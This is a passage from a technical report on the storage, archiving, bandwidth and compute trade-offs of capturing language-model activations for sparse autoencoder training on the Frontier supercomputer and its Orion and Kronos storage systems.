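Only about 12 PB of the total was scientific output. The other 90 PB or so was checkpoints, which are copies of the simulation's state used to restart it after a failure. The program saved a 150 to 180 TB checkpoint after each of its 625 main steps and deleted old ones as it went. If it kept ten at a time, its output and checkpoints together never took up more than about 14 PB.

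Frontier-E is therefore a good precedent for the two smaller reference datasets, because each of its checkpoints was larger than the one-layer dataset and its scientific output was 1.7 times the size of the all-layer dataset. It is a weaker precedent for the dense all-layer dataset, which would need 33 PB at once, for much longer than a week.

In March 2024, George and colleagues found 45 PB of physics data, 25 PB of fluid dynamics data and 21 PB of astrophysics data on Orion. The all-layer dataset would be a third the size of the astrophysics data, and the dense all-layer dataset would be larger than the fluid dynamics data. The 488 project directories averaged about 450 TB, nine times the quota for one work area. A project with seven members could hold that much without exceeding any default quota, so the average does not show how often OLCF grants more space.

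An activation project would also need unusually little computing time for the amount of data it stores, compared with these simulations. Frontier-E used more than 1.7 million node-hours. Capturing all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take about 300 node-hours at the speed assumed earlier, if the file system could keep up, and training the SAEs might take a few thousand more. The council could reasonably ask why a project that uses so little computing time needs 1% of Orion, especially when the data could be regenerated quickly.

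Frontiere and colleagues considered it impractical to save full-resolution particle snapshots for later analysis, so they analysed the data on the GPUs during the simulation. The analysis took 11.6% of the total time. The equivalent for activations is to generate them on the fly. A group asking for petabytes of storage should expect to explain why that would not work for its experiments. The strongest case would probably be a plan to train many different SAEs on the same activations.

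## Moving activations to the tape-backed archive

OLCF asks projects to move data they are no longer using off Orion, usually to Kronos, the nearline archive. Kronos does not purge files, but it is much smaller than Orion, and its default quota of 200 TB per project would hold less than 3% of the all-layer dataset. Without a quota exception, a group can archive one full layer or a compressed copy of many layers. It can also archive what it needs to regenerate the activations, which takes far less space.

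### Tape, and why users no longer read from it

Until early 2025, Oak Ridge's archive was HPSS (High Performance Storage System), which held most of its data on magnetic tape. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) describes a tape library with 81 drives and more than 17,000 cartridge slots, behind a 22 PB disk cache. The library's capacity was 180 PB, or about 10.6 TB per slot.

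Tape suits data that people rarely read. An idle cartridge uses no electricity, and a library can grow by adding cartridges without adding drives. Staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which stores 300 PB, describe tape as significantly cheaper than disk, according to South Shore Press' *Brookhaven achieves milestone with 300 petabytes stored at computing center*.

Reading from tape is slow to start because a robot has to fetch the right cartridge and load it into a free drive, which then winds the tape to the start of the file. The drive then reads quickly, but only in the order the data lies on the tape. The one-layer dataset would fill about 11 cartridges. If a program read the 6,700 shards in random order using a single drive, the robot would have to change cartridges for nearly every shard. At an assumed two minutes per change, the changes alone would take nine days. Reading each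 cartridge from start to finish would need only 11 changes, which would take 22 minutes.

This became a practical problem in 2024, when users had to move their data from HPSS to Kronos within a few months. Most large transfers at Oak Ridge go through Globus, a file transfer service run by the University of Chicago. But Globus has no information about which tape holds which file, so OLCF disabled it for HPSS (*2024 Notable System Changes*, 2024). Staff wrote a replacement that sorts the requested files by cartridge and reads each cartridge's files in a single pass. According to OLCF's *Notes on hsi_xfer*, the program ran two such streams at once, and each user could run only one copy. HPSS now includes similar sorting as a standard feature. The HPSS Collaboration's *HPSS Overview* (2026) describes a queue that organises read requests from all users by tape.

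OLCF shut HPSS down on 31 January 2025 and deleted any data users had left on it. Kronos keeps every file on disk, with 134 PB of space, and uses tape copies only for disaster recovery, so users don't have to wait for files to be read from tape. OLCF's *Goodbye HPSS, Hello Kronos* (2024) promises that they "will never need to recall a file from tape".

The drawback of Kronos is that its capacity is limited to its disks. Miller (2024) gives OLCF's share as 109 PB in *Kronos Nearline Storage System*, with the rest going to an Air Force weather programme. That is less than the 136 PB Abraham and colleagues give for HPSS, and less than a sixth of Orion's capacity. The all-layer dataset would take up 1.0% of Orion but 6.4% of OLCF's share of Kronos, and the dense all-layer dataset would take up 30% of that share.

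### What fits in 200 TB

Like Orion, Kronos has private, project-wide and public areas, but all three share one 200 TB quota. The table shows each dataset's size as a multiple of that quota, with and without the reductions from replay and 4-bit storage.

| Dataset | Full size | Multiple of 200 TB | With 320M tokens, 16 bits | With 320M tokens, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, d = 7,168 | 115 TB | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
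| One layer, Llama 3.1 405B | 262 TB | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All-layer | 7.0 PB | 35 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Dense all-layer | 33 PB | 165 | 6.6 | 1.7 |

The one-layer dataset fits on Kronos, but it is more than twice the default quota of the Orion work area. A group without a quota exception would have to bring it back to Orion and train on it in three parts.

The limit on Kronos also seems firmer than Orion's. Miller told users that Kronos enforces its quotas, so a copy that goes over the limit would probably fail partway through. Projects can ask for more space, but there may not be much available. Orion had 488 project directories in March 2024. If that many projects each filled 200 TB on Kronos, only about 11 PB of OLCF's share would be left. Most projects probably use far less than their quota, but a request for 7 PB would still be unusually large.

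In 2019, a cosmology team copied 2.9 PB to HPSS from the disks of Summit, Frontier's predecessor. Katrin Heitmann, who led the project, told Globus (2019) that computing centres want data off their disks faster than the team can analyse it. The team therefore kept a full copy on tape and planned to bring data back for each stage of the analysis. An activation project could retrieve its layers in stages in the same way, but 2.9 PB is more than 14 times the default quota on Kronos.

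#### Other restrictions

Frontier's compute nodes cannot access Kronos, so users copy files through the data transfer nodes, with Globus or ordinary Unix commands. AMReX-Astro's *Archiving Data on Kronos* describes a batch script that automatically finds and archives output from astrophysics simulations. An activation project could use a similar script to archive finished shards while the capture job is still running.

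Projects subject to export controls get no space on Kronos at all. They have to keep long-term copies somewhere else.

Kronos does not copy files above 45 TB to tape. Shards of 16 GiB are far below that limit, but if a group packed the one-layer dataset into a single 115 TB file, the only copy on Kronos would be the one on disk. (OLCF lists "no" under backups for two of the three archive areas. This contradicts its own description of the tape copies and is probably left over from HPSS, which had the same entry.)

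The tape copy protects against hardware failure more than against mistakes, because when a user changes a file on disk, Kronos updates the tape copy too. Globus overwrites files of the same name without warning, so if two capture runs both number their shards from zero, copying the second run into the first one's directory would replace the first run's shards. Giving each run its own directory prevents this.

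The 90-day limit after a project ends applies to Kronos too, so a group that wants to keep its results has to copy them to another site.

### How long the copies take

OLCF lists a maximum transfer rate of 200 GB/s between Kronos and the transfer nodes. At that rate, the all-layer dataset would take about 10 hours to move each way, and the dense all-layer dataset about 46 hours. The disks are faster. According to Miller, they wrote at 450 GB/s and read at 407 GB/s in acceptance tests in April 2024.

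But 200 GB/s is the total for all users, and one project is unlikely to get most of it. In the same tests, Globus reached 12 GB/s for a single client, which is probably the best guide to the speed of one transfer. OLCF allows three active Globus transfers per user and eight in total. If 12 GB/s is typical, one user could reach 36 GB/s and all Globus users together 96 GB/s, less than half of that 200 GB/s. A group that transferred each of 61 layers separately would have at least 58 transfers waiting, so OLCF advises users to put more data into fewer transfers.

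Measured speeds for long-distance copies are lower still. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) describes copying climate data from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to both Argonne and Oak Ridge in 2022. The 7.3 PB in the title is in binary units and equals 8.2 PB in decimal units, slightly more than the all-layer dataset. The job took 77 days, an average of 1.2 GB/s to each site.

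The bottleneck was Livermore's file system, not the network. It could supply data at only about 1.5 GB/s, so the team copied most files out of Livermore once and then passed them between the other two laboratories at up to 7.5 GB/s. Oak Ridge has since replaced its file system.

| Speed | Basis | One-layer | All-layer | Dense all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB/s | Kronos maximum, all users | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 46 hours |
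| 36 GB/s | Three Globus transfers, if their speeds add up | 53 minutes | 2.2 days | 11 days |
| 12 GB/s | One Globus client, Miller | 2.7 hours | 6.7 days | 32 days |
| 7.5 GB/s | Peak between Argonne and Oak Ridge, 2022 | 4.2 hours | 11 days | 51 days |
| 1.2 GB/s | Average for the climate data, 2022 | 26 hours | 66 days | 310 days |

The 12 GB/s row is the most relevant for copies between Orion and Kronos. At that speed, fetching one layer from the archive takes about as long as regenerating it on 100 Frontier nodes. The last two rows matter more when a project ends and the data must leave Oak Ridge. At the average speed of the climate transfer, project members would move less than half of the all-layer dataset in the 30 days they have to retrieve it.

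Writing the tape copies should not slow the transfer. Miller puts the tape system's capacity at about 2 PB a day for files larger than 1 GB, and one Globus client delivers about 1 PB a day. Files much smaller than 1 GB would probably reach tape more slowly, which is another reason to archive large shards.

#### Checking what arrives

Globus computes a checksum (a short code derived from a file's contents) at both ends of a transfer and resends the file if the checksums differ. Heitmann considered this reliability more important than speed. Her team usually analysed only part of its data, so it might not have noticed a damaged file until the original was gone. The same could happen to a group that studies 1% of its shards after training.

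These checks can take a long time for very large files. Zheng, Kordas and colleagues sped up both the transfer and the checking of terabyte-size files by splitting them into chunks (*Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities*, 2025). A dataset stored in 16 GiB shards is already split into pieces that Globus can move and check separately.

### What to keep so that a dataset can be rebuilt

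Activations are the output of a fixed calculation, so a group that keeps the inputs can usually delete the activations and recompute them later. The table lists what the group would need to do this for Kimi K2, with an SAE of 131,072 latents for each of the 61 layers.

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| 61 trained SAEs, 32 bits per value | 0.46 TB |
| 8 billion tokens, in their original texts | 0.03 TB |
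| Order of the tokens after shuffling | 0.06 TB |
| Model weights, at 8 bits per parameter | about 1 TB |
| Software, settings and random seeds | under 0.1 TB |
| Activations for 10 million tokens, all layers | 8.7 TB |

The total is about 10 TB, or 5% of the quota, and a single Globus client could copy it in about 15 minutes. A few of the items are easy to get wrong:

- The tokens have to stay grouped into texts, because each activation depends on the tokens before it. A shuffled list of tokens would be useless for this. If the model wrote some of the text itself, the group should keep what it wrote and not only the prompts, since a second run might produce different answers.
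- A random seed reproduces the shuffle only if the software still turns seeds into random numbers in the same way. Saving the order itself takes 8 bytes per token, which is cheap insurance.
- The name of a model is not enough to identify it, because developers sometimes update or withdraw weights. A copy of the weights removes the doubt.
- The settings should include the number format, the maximum text length, the batch size and the number of GPUs that shared each layer.

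### When a rebuilt dataset is not the same

Even with all of this, the new activations may not match the old ones exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, the next number bf16 can represent after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives a total of 258. GPUs usually add with more precision, which makes the differences smaller but does not remove them. The order can change with the type of GPU, the version of its mathematical libraries, the batch size and the way the software divides a layer among GPUs.

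In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can change which experts process a token, and the token's activation then changes by much more than the rounding error. In Kimi K2, this can happen when the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts for a token have almost equal scores.

Yeung's GPT-2 experiments showed that small differences mostly do no harm when a finished SAE is run on new activations, but they affect retraining far more. A group that has published findings about particular features should archive the SAE itself, because retraining from the same recipe would probably produce a somewhat different one.

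The group can check a rebuild against the 10 million archived activations by running the same texts through the new setup, comparing the vectors, and seeing whether the archived SAEs respond to both versions in the same way. To measure how much difference is normal, it could capture the sample twice at the start, with different batch sizes. A much larger difference later would point to an error, such as the wrong layer or the wrong version of the weights.

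The group cannot rebuild the activations if it can no longer run the model, for example because it had only temporary access to unreleased weights. In that case, the activations themselves are worth archiving, compressed if the full dataset exceeds the quota.

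## Reading activations back fast enough to train on them

Training an SAE on a stored dataset requires reading every activation back at least once. SAEs are small networks that finish a training step quickly, and each token takes up several kilobytes as activations instead of a few bytes as text. The GPUs can therefore sit idle while they wait for data from Orion. Whether this happens depends mainly on the width of the dictionary and how many nodes are reading at once.

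### The read rate an SAE needs

Nearly all the work of training an SAE is matrix multiplication. For each token, the encoder multiplies d values by a matrix with d × M entries. That takes d·M multiplications and about as many additions, or 2·d·M operations. The decoder takes another 2·d·M. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much as these two steps together. The total is about 12·d·M operations per token. (A program can skip part of the backward pass because the stored activations never change, which brings the total closer to 10·d·M.)

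Each token takes up d·b bytes, where b is the number of bytes per stored value. GPUs that sustain F operations per second get through F/(12·d·M) tokens per second, so the read rate is

bytes per second = F·b / (12·M)

The required read rate doesn't depend on the model's hidden size, so an SAE for Llama 3.1 405B needs the same rate as one for Kimi K2 with the same dictionary width, although it takes 2.3 times as long to process the same number of tokens. The number of layers doesn't affect the rate either, so a crosscoder that reads all 61 layers of Kimi K2 needs no more bytes per second than an SAE for one layer. A wider dictionary needs a lower rate because the GPUs do more computation on each activation. Storing 4 bits per value instead of 16 cuts the rate to a quarter, although the program then has to unpack the values.

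In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch to train an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each batch had 4,096 activations, and an activation from Gemma 2 9B takes up 14,336 bytes at 32 bits per value. The chips therefore used 58.7 MB every 45 milliseconds, or 1.3 GB/s, which is consistent with their statement that a single SAE on this model needs more than 1 GiB/s from disk.

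The formula gives nearly the same result, 1.27 GB/s, for eight TPUv3 chips sustaining about 500 trillion operations per second in total. Each chip's peak is 123 trillion, and Lieberum and colleagues report that the chips ran at 50.8% of peak.

#### Sparse kernels raise the demand

The count of 12·d·M assumes that the GPUs multiply by every entry of both matrices. But most latents are zero for any given token, and a sparse kernel is a GPU routine that skips them. With 100 active latents out of 131,072, the decoder and the whole backward pass need less than 1% of the usual arithmetic. The encoder must still compute all M values to find the active ones, so about 2·d·M operations remain, a sixth of the original total. The SAE then trains up to six times as fast and needs up to six times the read rate.

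The real increase would be less than sixfold because GPUs are less efficient at fetching scattered rows of a matrix, and the optimiser usually still updates every weight at every step. For 131,072 latents and d = 7,168, each update reads and writes about 50 GB of GPU memory if all the numbers have 32 bits. That takes about 5 milliseconds on a Frontier node, compared with 17 milliseconds for the encoder. The SAE would then need about 2.7 GB/s instead of the sixfold figure of 3.5 GB/s.

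#### What this means for Frontier

A Frontier node sustains 460 trillion operations per second at 30% of peak, the same fraction assumed earlier for running the language model. The table gives the read rates for activations stored at 16 bits per value.

| Latents | One node | One node, sparse kernels (upper limit) | 100 nodes | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4.7 GB/s | 28 GB/s | 467 GB/s | 46 TB/s |
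| 65,536 | 1.2 GB/s | 7.0 GB/s | 117 GB/s | 12 TB/s |
| 131,072 | 0.58 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s | 58 GB/s | 5.8 TB/s |
| 1,048,576 | 0.07 GB/s | 0.4 GB/s | 7.3 GB/s | 0.7 TB/s |

OLCF lists a peak read speed of 5.5 TB/s for Orion's hard disks. Divided among Frontier's 9,856 nodes, that is 0.56 GB/s each, almost exactly what a node needs to train SAEs with 131,072 latents. Orion could therefore just about keep up if every node were training SAEs of that width. With 16,384 latents, the GPUs would be idle almost 90% of the time.

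One node on its own has no such problem. Even the narrowest SAE in the table needs less than a thousandth of Orion's peak.

A hundred nodes training wide SAEs would use about 1% of Orion's peak bandwidth, which is also their share of the machine. If the SAEs had only 16,384 latents, the same nodes would use 8.5%, and the network could become the bottleneck before the disks do. If all 100 nodes are in one group, that group's direct links to Orion carry 250 GB/s, a little over half of what the job needs.

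The 30% figure could be too high or too low. Frontiere and colleagues sustained 26.5% to 28% of the 32-bit peak in their cosmology simulation, but SAE training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs better. At the 58% of peak measured for matrix multiplication alone, the required read rates would nearly double. Training in 32-bit arithmetic would need much less bandwidth. *Frontier* reports 24 trillion 32-bit operations per second on each half of an MI250X, less than a quarter of the 16-bit rate.

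The data also has to move from CPU memory to the GPUs. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs this copy took longer than the training step itself, so they gave each chip a different part of the batch. For larger SAEs they divided the dictionary among the chips, which means every chip needs the whole batch. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on a Frontier node, sending every activation to all eight GPU halves would require 37 GB/s, well below the 180 GB/s measured for those links.

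### How much bandwidth Orion delivers

The 5.5 TB/s is a theoretical peak. *Frontier* describes tests in which programs read large files at 4.9 TB/s, about 90% of that peak, but benchmarks like this have thousands of nodes reading in an ideal pattern. In *Frontier NVMe*, a training talk for Oak Ridge's users, Zimmer (2023) gave a range of 2 to 5 TB/s for the hard disks.

The best public record of a large production job comes from the Frontier-E cosmology simulation. Frontiere and colleagues report an effective write speed of 5.45 TB/s, above Orion's peak of 4.6 TB/s. They divide the total volume written, about 100 PB, by the 5.1 hours the simulation spent waiting for writes. The result exceeds Orion's peak because the simulation waited only for each node to write to its own flash drives, which took tens of seconds for a checkpoint of 150 to 180 TB. A background thread then copied the files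 to Orion while the simulation continued.

The background copies to Orion ran at 0.75 to 3.7 TB/s, or 16% to 80% of the peak write speed. Frontiere and colleagues attribute the variation to complex access patterns and to Lustre's own variability. Their job used 9,000 nodes and had few other jobs competing with it, so the variation should be at least as large for a smaller job.

#### Other users and other workloads

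A project shares Orion's bandwidth with hundreds of others, most of which mainly write. In the last three months of 2023, the jobs that George and colleagues had logs for read 1 PB in total, a tenth of what they wrote. An SAE project would mainly read. Training ten SAEs separately on the one-layer dataset would read 1.15 PB. One pass over the all-layer dataset would read seven times as much as the logged jobs did in those three months.

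Orion could still handle the load, since 1 PB in three months is a tiny fraction of what it can deliver. But staff have had little reason to tune it for long, continuous reading, and a project that does a lot of it would stand out.

Performance also changes over time. Two of the problems behind Orion's poor start to 2025 could have stopped a training job. The Lustre bug left threads stuck until staff upgraded the software. Switching to backup servers was also slow, and programs cannot read the files on a failed server's drives until the switch is complete. Frenza reports that staff drastically reduced the switching time, but gives no figures for this or for the bandwidth lost.

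In *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026) measured how much run times varied when they ran four programs repeatedly on 64 Frontier nodes over four months in 2024 and 2025. Runs of DeepCAM, which trains a neural network on 8.8 TB of climate data, took up to 2.6 times as long as the fastest one. The study is about the network and does not show that storage caused the delays. The run time of a physics simulation that does not train on a large dataset also varied, by a factor of up to 1.8. But reads from Orion use the same network, so a group should allow extra time for slow days.

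#### The trouble with one shared file

An unsuitable file layout can waste far more time than these variations. *The XMAGNET exascale MHD simulations of SMBH feedback in galaxy groups* (Grete, O'Shea and colleagues, 2025) describes moving a galaxy simulation to Frontier in 2023. The program used HDF5, a common format for scientific data, and all the nodes wrote to a single file. This had worked well enough on Summit. On Frontier, with the default settings, writing one output file took more than half an hour. Some runs crashed, and others stalled without an error message and wasted computing time.

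Grete and colleagues cut the time to about three minutes by turning off Orion's self-extending layout, spreading the file over a fixed number of storage targets, and stopping the software from gathering data on a few nodes before writing. Writes still stalled sometimes. Adding support for ADIOS2, a library that separates the simulation from the file system, then removed the bottleneck.

These problems occurred during writing. Reading avoids some of them because readers do not compete for exclusive locks, but capturing activations into a single HDF5 file would carry a similar risk. Using separate shards of 10 to 20 GiB avoids that risk.

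#### How long one pass takes

The next table shows how long it takes to read each reference dataset once, at Orion's peak and at 1% of that peak (55 GB/s), a fair share for 100 nodes. The last two columns show how long 100 nodes would need to train one SAE per layer if they never waited for data.

| Dataset | Reading at 5.5 TB/s | Reading at 55 GB/s | Training, 131,072 latents | Training, 16,384 latents |
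|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | 21 seconds | 35 minutes | 33 minutes | 4 minutes |
| All-layer | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 33 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Dense all-layer | 1.7 hours | 7.0 days | 6.5 days | 20 hours |

Reading activations takes about as long as training on them when the dictionaries are wide, so a group that gets its fair share of file system bandwidth loses little time. But when the dictionaries are narrow, reading takes eight times as long as training.

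The training times for a single layer are optimistic because one SAE cannot make good use of 100 nodes. With batches of 4,096, each node would get about 41 activations per step and would spend most of its time exchanging results with the other nodes. Training a separate SAE on each node is more practical. An SAE with 131,072 latents then takes about 55 hours for 8 billion tokens, and 61 nodes could train one SAE for every layer in that time while reading 36 GB/s in total.

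### Ways to keep the GPUs supplied

A group training wide dictionaries on a few dozen nodes needs only the first two methods below. Sharing reads and copying data to the nodes' own drives matter more when dictionaries are narrow, kernels are sparse, or training makes repeated passes over the same data.

#### Reading whole shards in order

Orion stores almost all of a large shard on hard disks, which are fast only when reading long stretches of data in sequence. A typical hard disk can jump to about 100 random positions per second. If all 47,700 of Orion's disks fetched a 14 KB activation with each jump, they would deliver 68 GB/s, about 1% of the peak. The real figure would be lower, because Orion spreads blocks over several disks. A training program should therefore read each shard from start to finish and rely on the shuffling done beforehand.

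It should also read from several shards at once, because each shard is on a single hard-disk target. Orion's peak read speed works out to about 6 GB/s per target, which is barely enough for a node with 16,384 latents, even if nobody else is using the target.

If 100 jobs start at the same time and all begin with the first shard, they all read from the same storage target. Unless the server still has the data in memory, each job gets about 60 MB/s, a tenth of what it needs to train 131,072 latents. Starting each job at a different shard avoids this.

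#### Reading ahead into memory

A simple training program loads a shard, trains on it, and then loads the next one, so the GPUs are idle during each load. At 6 GB/s, a 16 GiB shard takes about 3 seconds to load. With 131,072 latents, the GPUs need 29 seconds to train on it, so they would be idle about 9% of the time. With 16,384 latents, they would need less than 4 seconds and would be idle over 40% of the time.

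The program can avoid these pauses by loading the next shards in the background while the GPUs work, much like Frontier-E's background copies but in the other direction. The preloaded shards form a buffer that also covers short interruptions. A program might use 300 GB of a Frontier node's 512 GB of CPU memory for this buffer, enough to hold data for almost nine minutes of training with 131,072 latents, or about one minute with 16,384.

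A buffer doesn't help if a read never finishes. When Grete and colleagues were having trouble with unreliable writes, their job scripts monitored the simulation's text output and ended the job if nothing new appeared for a minute. A training script could do the same, as long as it saves the SAE regularly and can resume from the last copy.

#### Sharing one read among several SAEs

If every SAE for a site read the same stored activations separately, the demand on the disks would multiply. Lieberum and colleagues therefore put servers between the disks and the training jobs:

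1. Several servers divide the dataset for one site among them, and each reads its own continuous section into a buffer in memory.
2. The training jobs request batches from the servers as they need them.
3. The servers keep reading new data and replace the oldest batches in the buffer.
4. Each job keeps track of the batches it has used. If it falls behind, because it crashed or has a wider dictionary, the servers go through the dataset again and supply what it missed.

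In the formula, M becomes the total number of latents in all the SAEs that share the data. For ten SAEs with 16,384 latents each, on ten nodes, sharing would cut the combined read rate from 47 GB/s to 4.7 GB/s and the total read from Orion from 1.15 PB to 115 TB.

The servers still have to send 47 GB/s over the network. *Frontier* reports tests on the whole machine in which each of a node's four network cards received between 3 and 17.5 GB/s, with the lowest rates for traffic between groups. If the cards send about as fast as they receive, one server node might be enough when all the nodes are in the same group, and four would nearly always be enough.

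The drawback is that jobs running at different speeds do not all receive the same data in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth this inconsistency. The inconsistency matters more for groups comparing individual features between SAEs, since Yeung found in experiments on GPT-2 that even tiny changes early in training alter which features an SAE learns.

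A simpler way to share data on Frontier is to train eight SAEs side by side on each node, using the same batches but different sparsity settings. Each node has eight GPU halves with 64 GB of memory each, and an SAE with 131,072 latents for d = 7,168 needs about 30 GB for its weights and optimiser state, so it fits on one half. The node reads a single stream of data for all eight SAEs, at only 0.07 GB/s. For Llama 3.1 405B, an SAE with the same number of latents would need 69 GB and would not fit on one GPU half.

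#### Copying shards to the nodes' own drives

Together, the flash drives inside the nodes are much faster than Orion. OLCF puts their combined peak read speed at more than 75 TB/s, 14 times that of Orion's hard disks. *Frontier* reports a measured 7.1 GB/s per node, or 66.8 TB/s for the 9,408 nodes the machine had at the time. That measured rate is enough for every dense-kernel case in the table above and for sparse kernels with at least 65,536 latents.

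Each node's drives hold about 3.5 TB, so the one-layer dataset would fill 33 nodes and the all-layer dataset about 2,000. The dense all-layer dataset would need about 9,400 nodes, nearly the whole machine.

A job has to request the drives when it starts. At the measured write speed of 4.2 GB/s, filling a node's drives takes 14 minutes. The data is split across the two drives without redundancy, so if one fails, the node loses its copy and has to fetch it again.

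Copying activations to a node's own drives doesn't help when an SAE reads each one only once, because every byte still has to come from Orion first. It helps when the job reads the same data repeatedly, which is when Zimmer recommends it. In replay, for example, a buffer of 320 million activations takes up 4.6 TB at 16 bits per value, slightly too much for one node, but only 2.3 TB at 8 bits and 1.1 TB at 4 bits. After copying the buffer once, which would take a few minutes, the node could make all 25 passes from its own drives. Orion would deliver 1.1 or 2.3 TB instead of 25 times as much.

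The usual way to train on many nodes, giving each its own part of the dataset, works less well for a single SAE. After every step, the nodes would have to combine their updates to all 1.9 billion weights, or 7.5 GB of data. Even at the network's peak speed, that takes at least 75 milliseconds, while each node needs only about 3 milliseconds for its part of the computation if 33 nodes share a batch of 4,096. Lieberum and colleagues also found that this exchange added substantial overhead, and used this method mainly for their narrowest SAEs.

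The drives of many nodes can instead act as one shared cache. If 33 nodes each train a different SAE on the one-layer dataset, each node can store one part and pass its shards to the others over the network. Every SAE then trains on the whole dataset, but the nodes read it from Orion only once, for a total of 115 TB instead of 3.8 PB. Zimmer said that software for this purpose, the High Velocity AI Cache, was coming to Frontier. With it, users do not have to split the dataset themselves.

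*Frontier* reports a read speed of 11.7 TB/s for Orion's own flash tier, and the one-layer dataset would take up only 1% of its space, but staff already struggle to keep that tier from filling up. A group that finds the default layout too slow would do better to ask OLCF for help. Frenza listed custom layouts for individual projects among the improvements staff wanted to try.

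## When to recompute activations instead of storing them

A group can avoid quotas, purges and slow reads by rerunning the language model each time it trains an SAE instead of storing activations, but this takes more computing time. Research groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether this is worthwhile, partly because they had different hardware and planned their experiments differently.

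### Two opposite practices

Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations because, by their calculations, keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general. They also wanted to vary an SAE's sparsity separately from its other settings and to retrain SAEs at will. Google did the same for Gemma Scope 2, storing the 110 PB of data that Google DeepMind (2025) reports. For that release, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with four combinations of width and sparsity at an ordinary site, and with 14 on the residual stream at four chosen layers of each model.

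Llama Scope generated its activations on the fly because saving them in advance would have required an estimated 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of 500 MB/s, more than the project had. At 8 KB per activation, 2 TB holds only about 250 million activations from one site, so a cache as large as Gemma Scope's would have needed even more space.

In their program, the language model writes activations to a buffer and the SAE trains on them, with the model refilling the buffer each time the SAE has used half of the activations. Because the program reshuffles the whole buffer at each refill, half of the contents soon come from the latest refill, a quarter from the one before, an eighth from the one before that, and so on. The SAE therefore trains on the activations of any one text over several rounds. A 300 GB buffer in the CPU memory of a Frontier node would hold 21 million activations with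 d = 7,168, about 20 times as many as one of Gemma Scope's shuffling buckets. The main drawback, as He and colleagues note, is that training SAEs of several widths repeats the same forward passes.

The sparsify library, from the research group EleutherAI, recomputes activations instead of storing them. According to EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this lets the library scale to very large models and datasets without any storage for activations, but makes it slower to try different settings. Support for caching is on the library's to-do list.

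Draye and colleagues support both storing activations and generating them on the fly in CLT-Forge. They recommend on-the-fly generation for quick experiments with architectures and settings, whereas Lieberum and colleagues and EleutherAI consider a cache most useful for that kind of work. The advice probably differs because the experiments differ. Building a cache would be worthwhile for repeated full-length runs on the same site, but not for a short trial or for trials that each read a different site.

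Lieberum and colleagues name three conditions that would favour on-the-fly generation: a hard limit on disk space, slow reads, and knowing the exact SAE settings in advance. The third most affects how much computation a cache would save. If a group knows every width and sparsity it wants, it can train all the SAEs side by side while the model runs once. A cache saves computation only for runs the group decides on later, for example because the first results look wrong.

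### How a forward pass compares with an SAE step

If the model uses P parameters per token, a forward pass takes about 2P operations, against 12·d·M for an SAE step, so the ratio between them is

forward pass ÷ SAE step = P / (6·d·M)

The table gives this ratio for three dictionary widths. The last column shows the width at which the two costs are equal.

| Model | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Width for equal cost |
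|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 251 | 31 | 3.9 | 4.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 860,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 45 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 740,000 |

With 131,072 latents, it would take 31 nodes running Llama to supply one node training an SAE. DeepSeek-V3 would need only six or seven because it uses far fewer parameters per token. With a million latents, running DeepSeek-V3 takes less computation than training the SAE on its activations, so recomputing them would less than double the computation for a run.

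These ratios assume that the group trains one SAE per forward pass. A single pass produces the activations of every layer, so a group that trains an SAE for each layer at once can share the pass among all of them. With 131,072 latents per layer, running the model then adds only 11% to the compute needed to train the SAEs for DeepSeek-V3 and 25% for Llama. A group that wants just one layer can stop the model once it reaches that layer, which halves the compute per pass for a layer in the middle.

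Assuming 30% of peak performance, as elsewhere in this report, processing 8 billion tokens on Frontier takes about 3,900 node-hours for Llama 3.1 405B and 360 for DeepSeek-V3. The whole machine could do this in 24 minutes for Llama and just over two minutes for DeepSeek-V3. Training one SAE with 131,072 latents on the resulting activations takes about 125 node-hours for Llama and 55 for DeepSeek-V3.

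#### What these figures leave out

The assumed efficiency of 30% of peak is probably too high for mixture-of-experts models. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 at 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU node, which is about 0.9 × 10^15 useful operations per second. Goodfire does not name the GPUs, but if they were Nvidia H100s, this is about 11% of their 16-bit peak. At the same efficiency on Frontier, DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 1,000 node-hours instead of 360.

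Memory is a second problem, because neither Llama at 16 bits per parameter nor DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits fits in the GPU memory of one Frontier node. The job would have to divide the model among at least two nodes, which exchange data over the network during every pass. With on-the-fly generation, these nodes also stay occupied for as long as the SAE is training, and a crash in either generation or training stops both.

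SAE training could also come to require less compute. With ideal sparse kernels, the ratio of forward-pass compute to SAE training compute for DeepSeek-V3 at 131,072 latents would rise from 6.6 to about 39.

The figures also exclude writing, shuffling and reading the cached files. Draye and colleagues measured some of these steps for a small model. Reading from a cache was faster than computing activations on the fly, but building the cache took extra time, so caching saved time only after enough reuses. Fewer reuses were needed when more workers built the cache in parallel. They conclude that a cache is substantially more efficient once a group uses each activation several times.

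### Testing the cost claim with current prices

Lieberum and colleagues did not publish the calculation behind their factor of ten, but list prices allow a rough check. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at the equivalent of $0.02 per GiB per month. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a node with eight H100s at $41.53 an hour in most US regions. The next AWS price update is due in October 2026.

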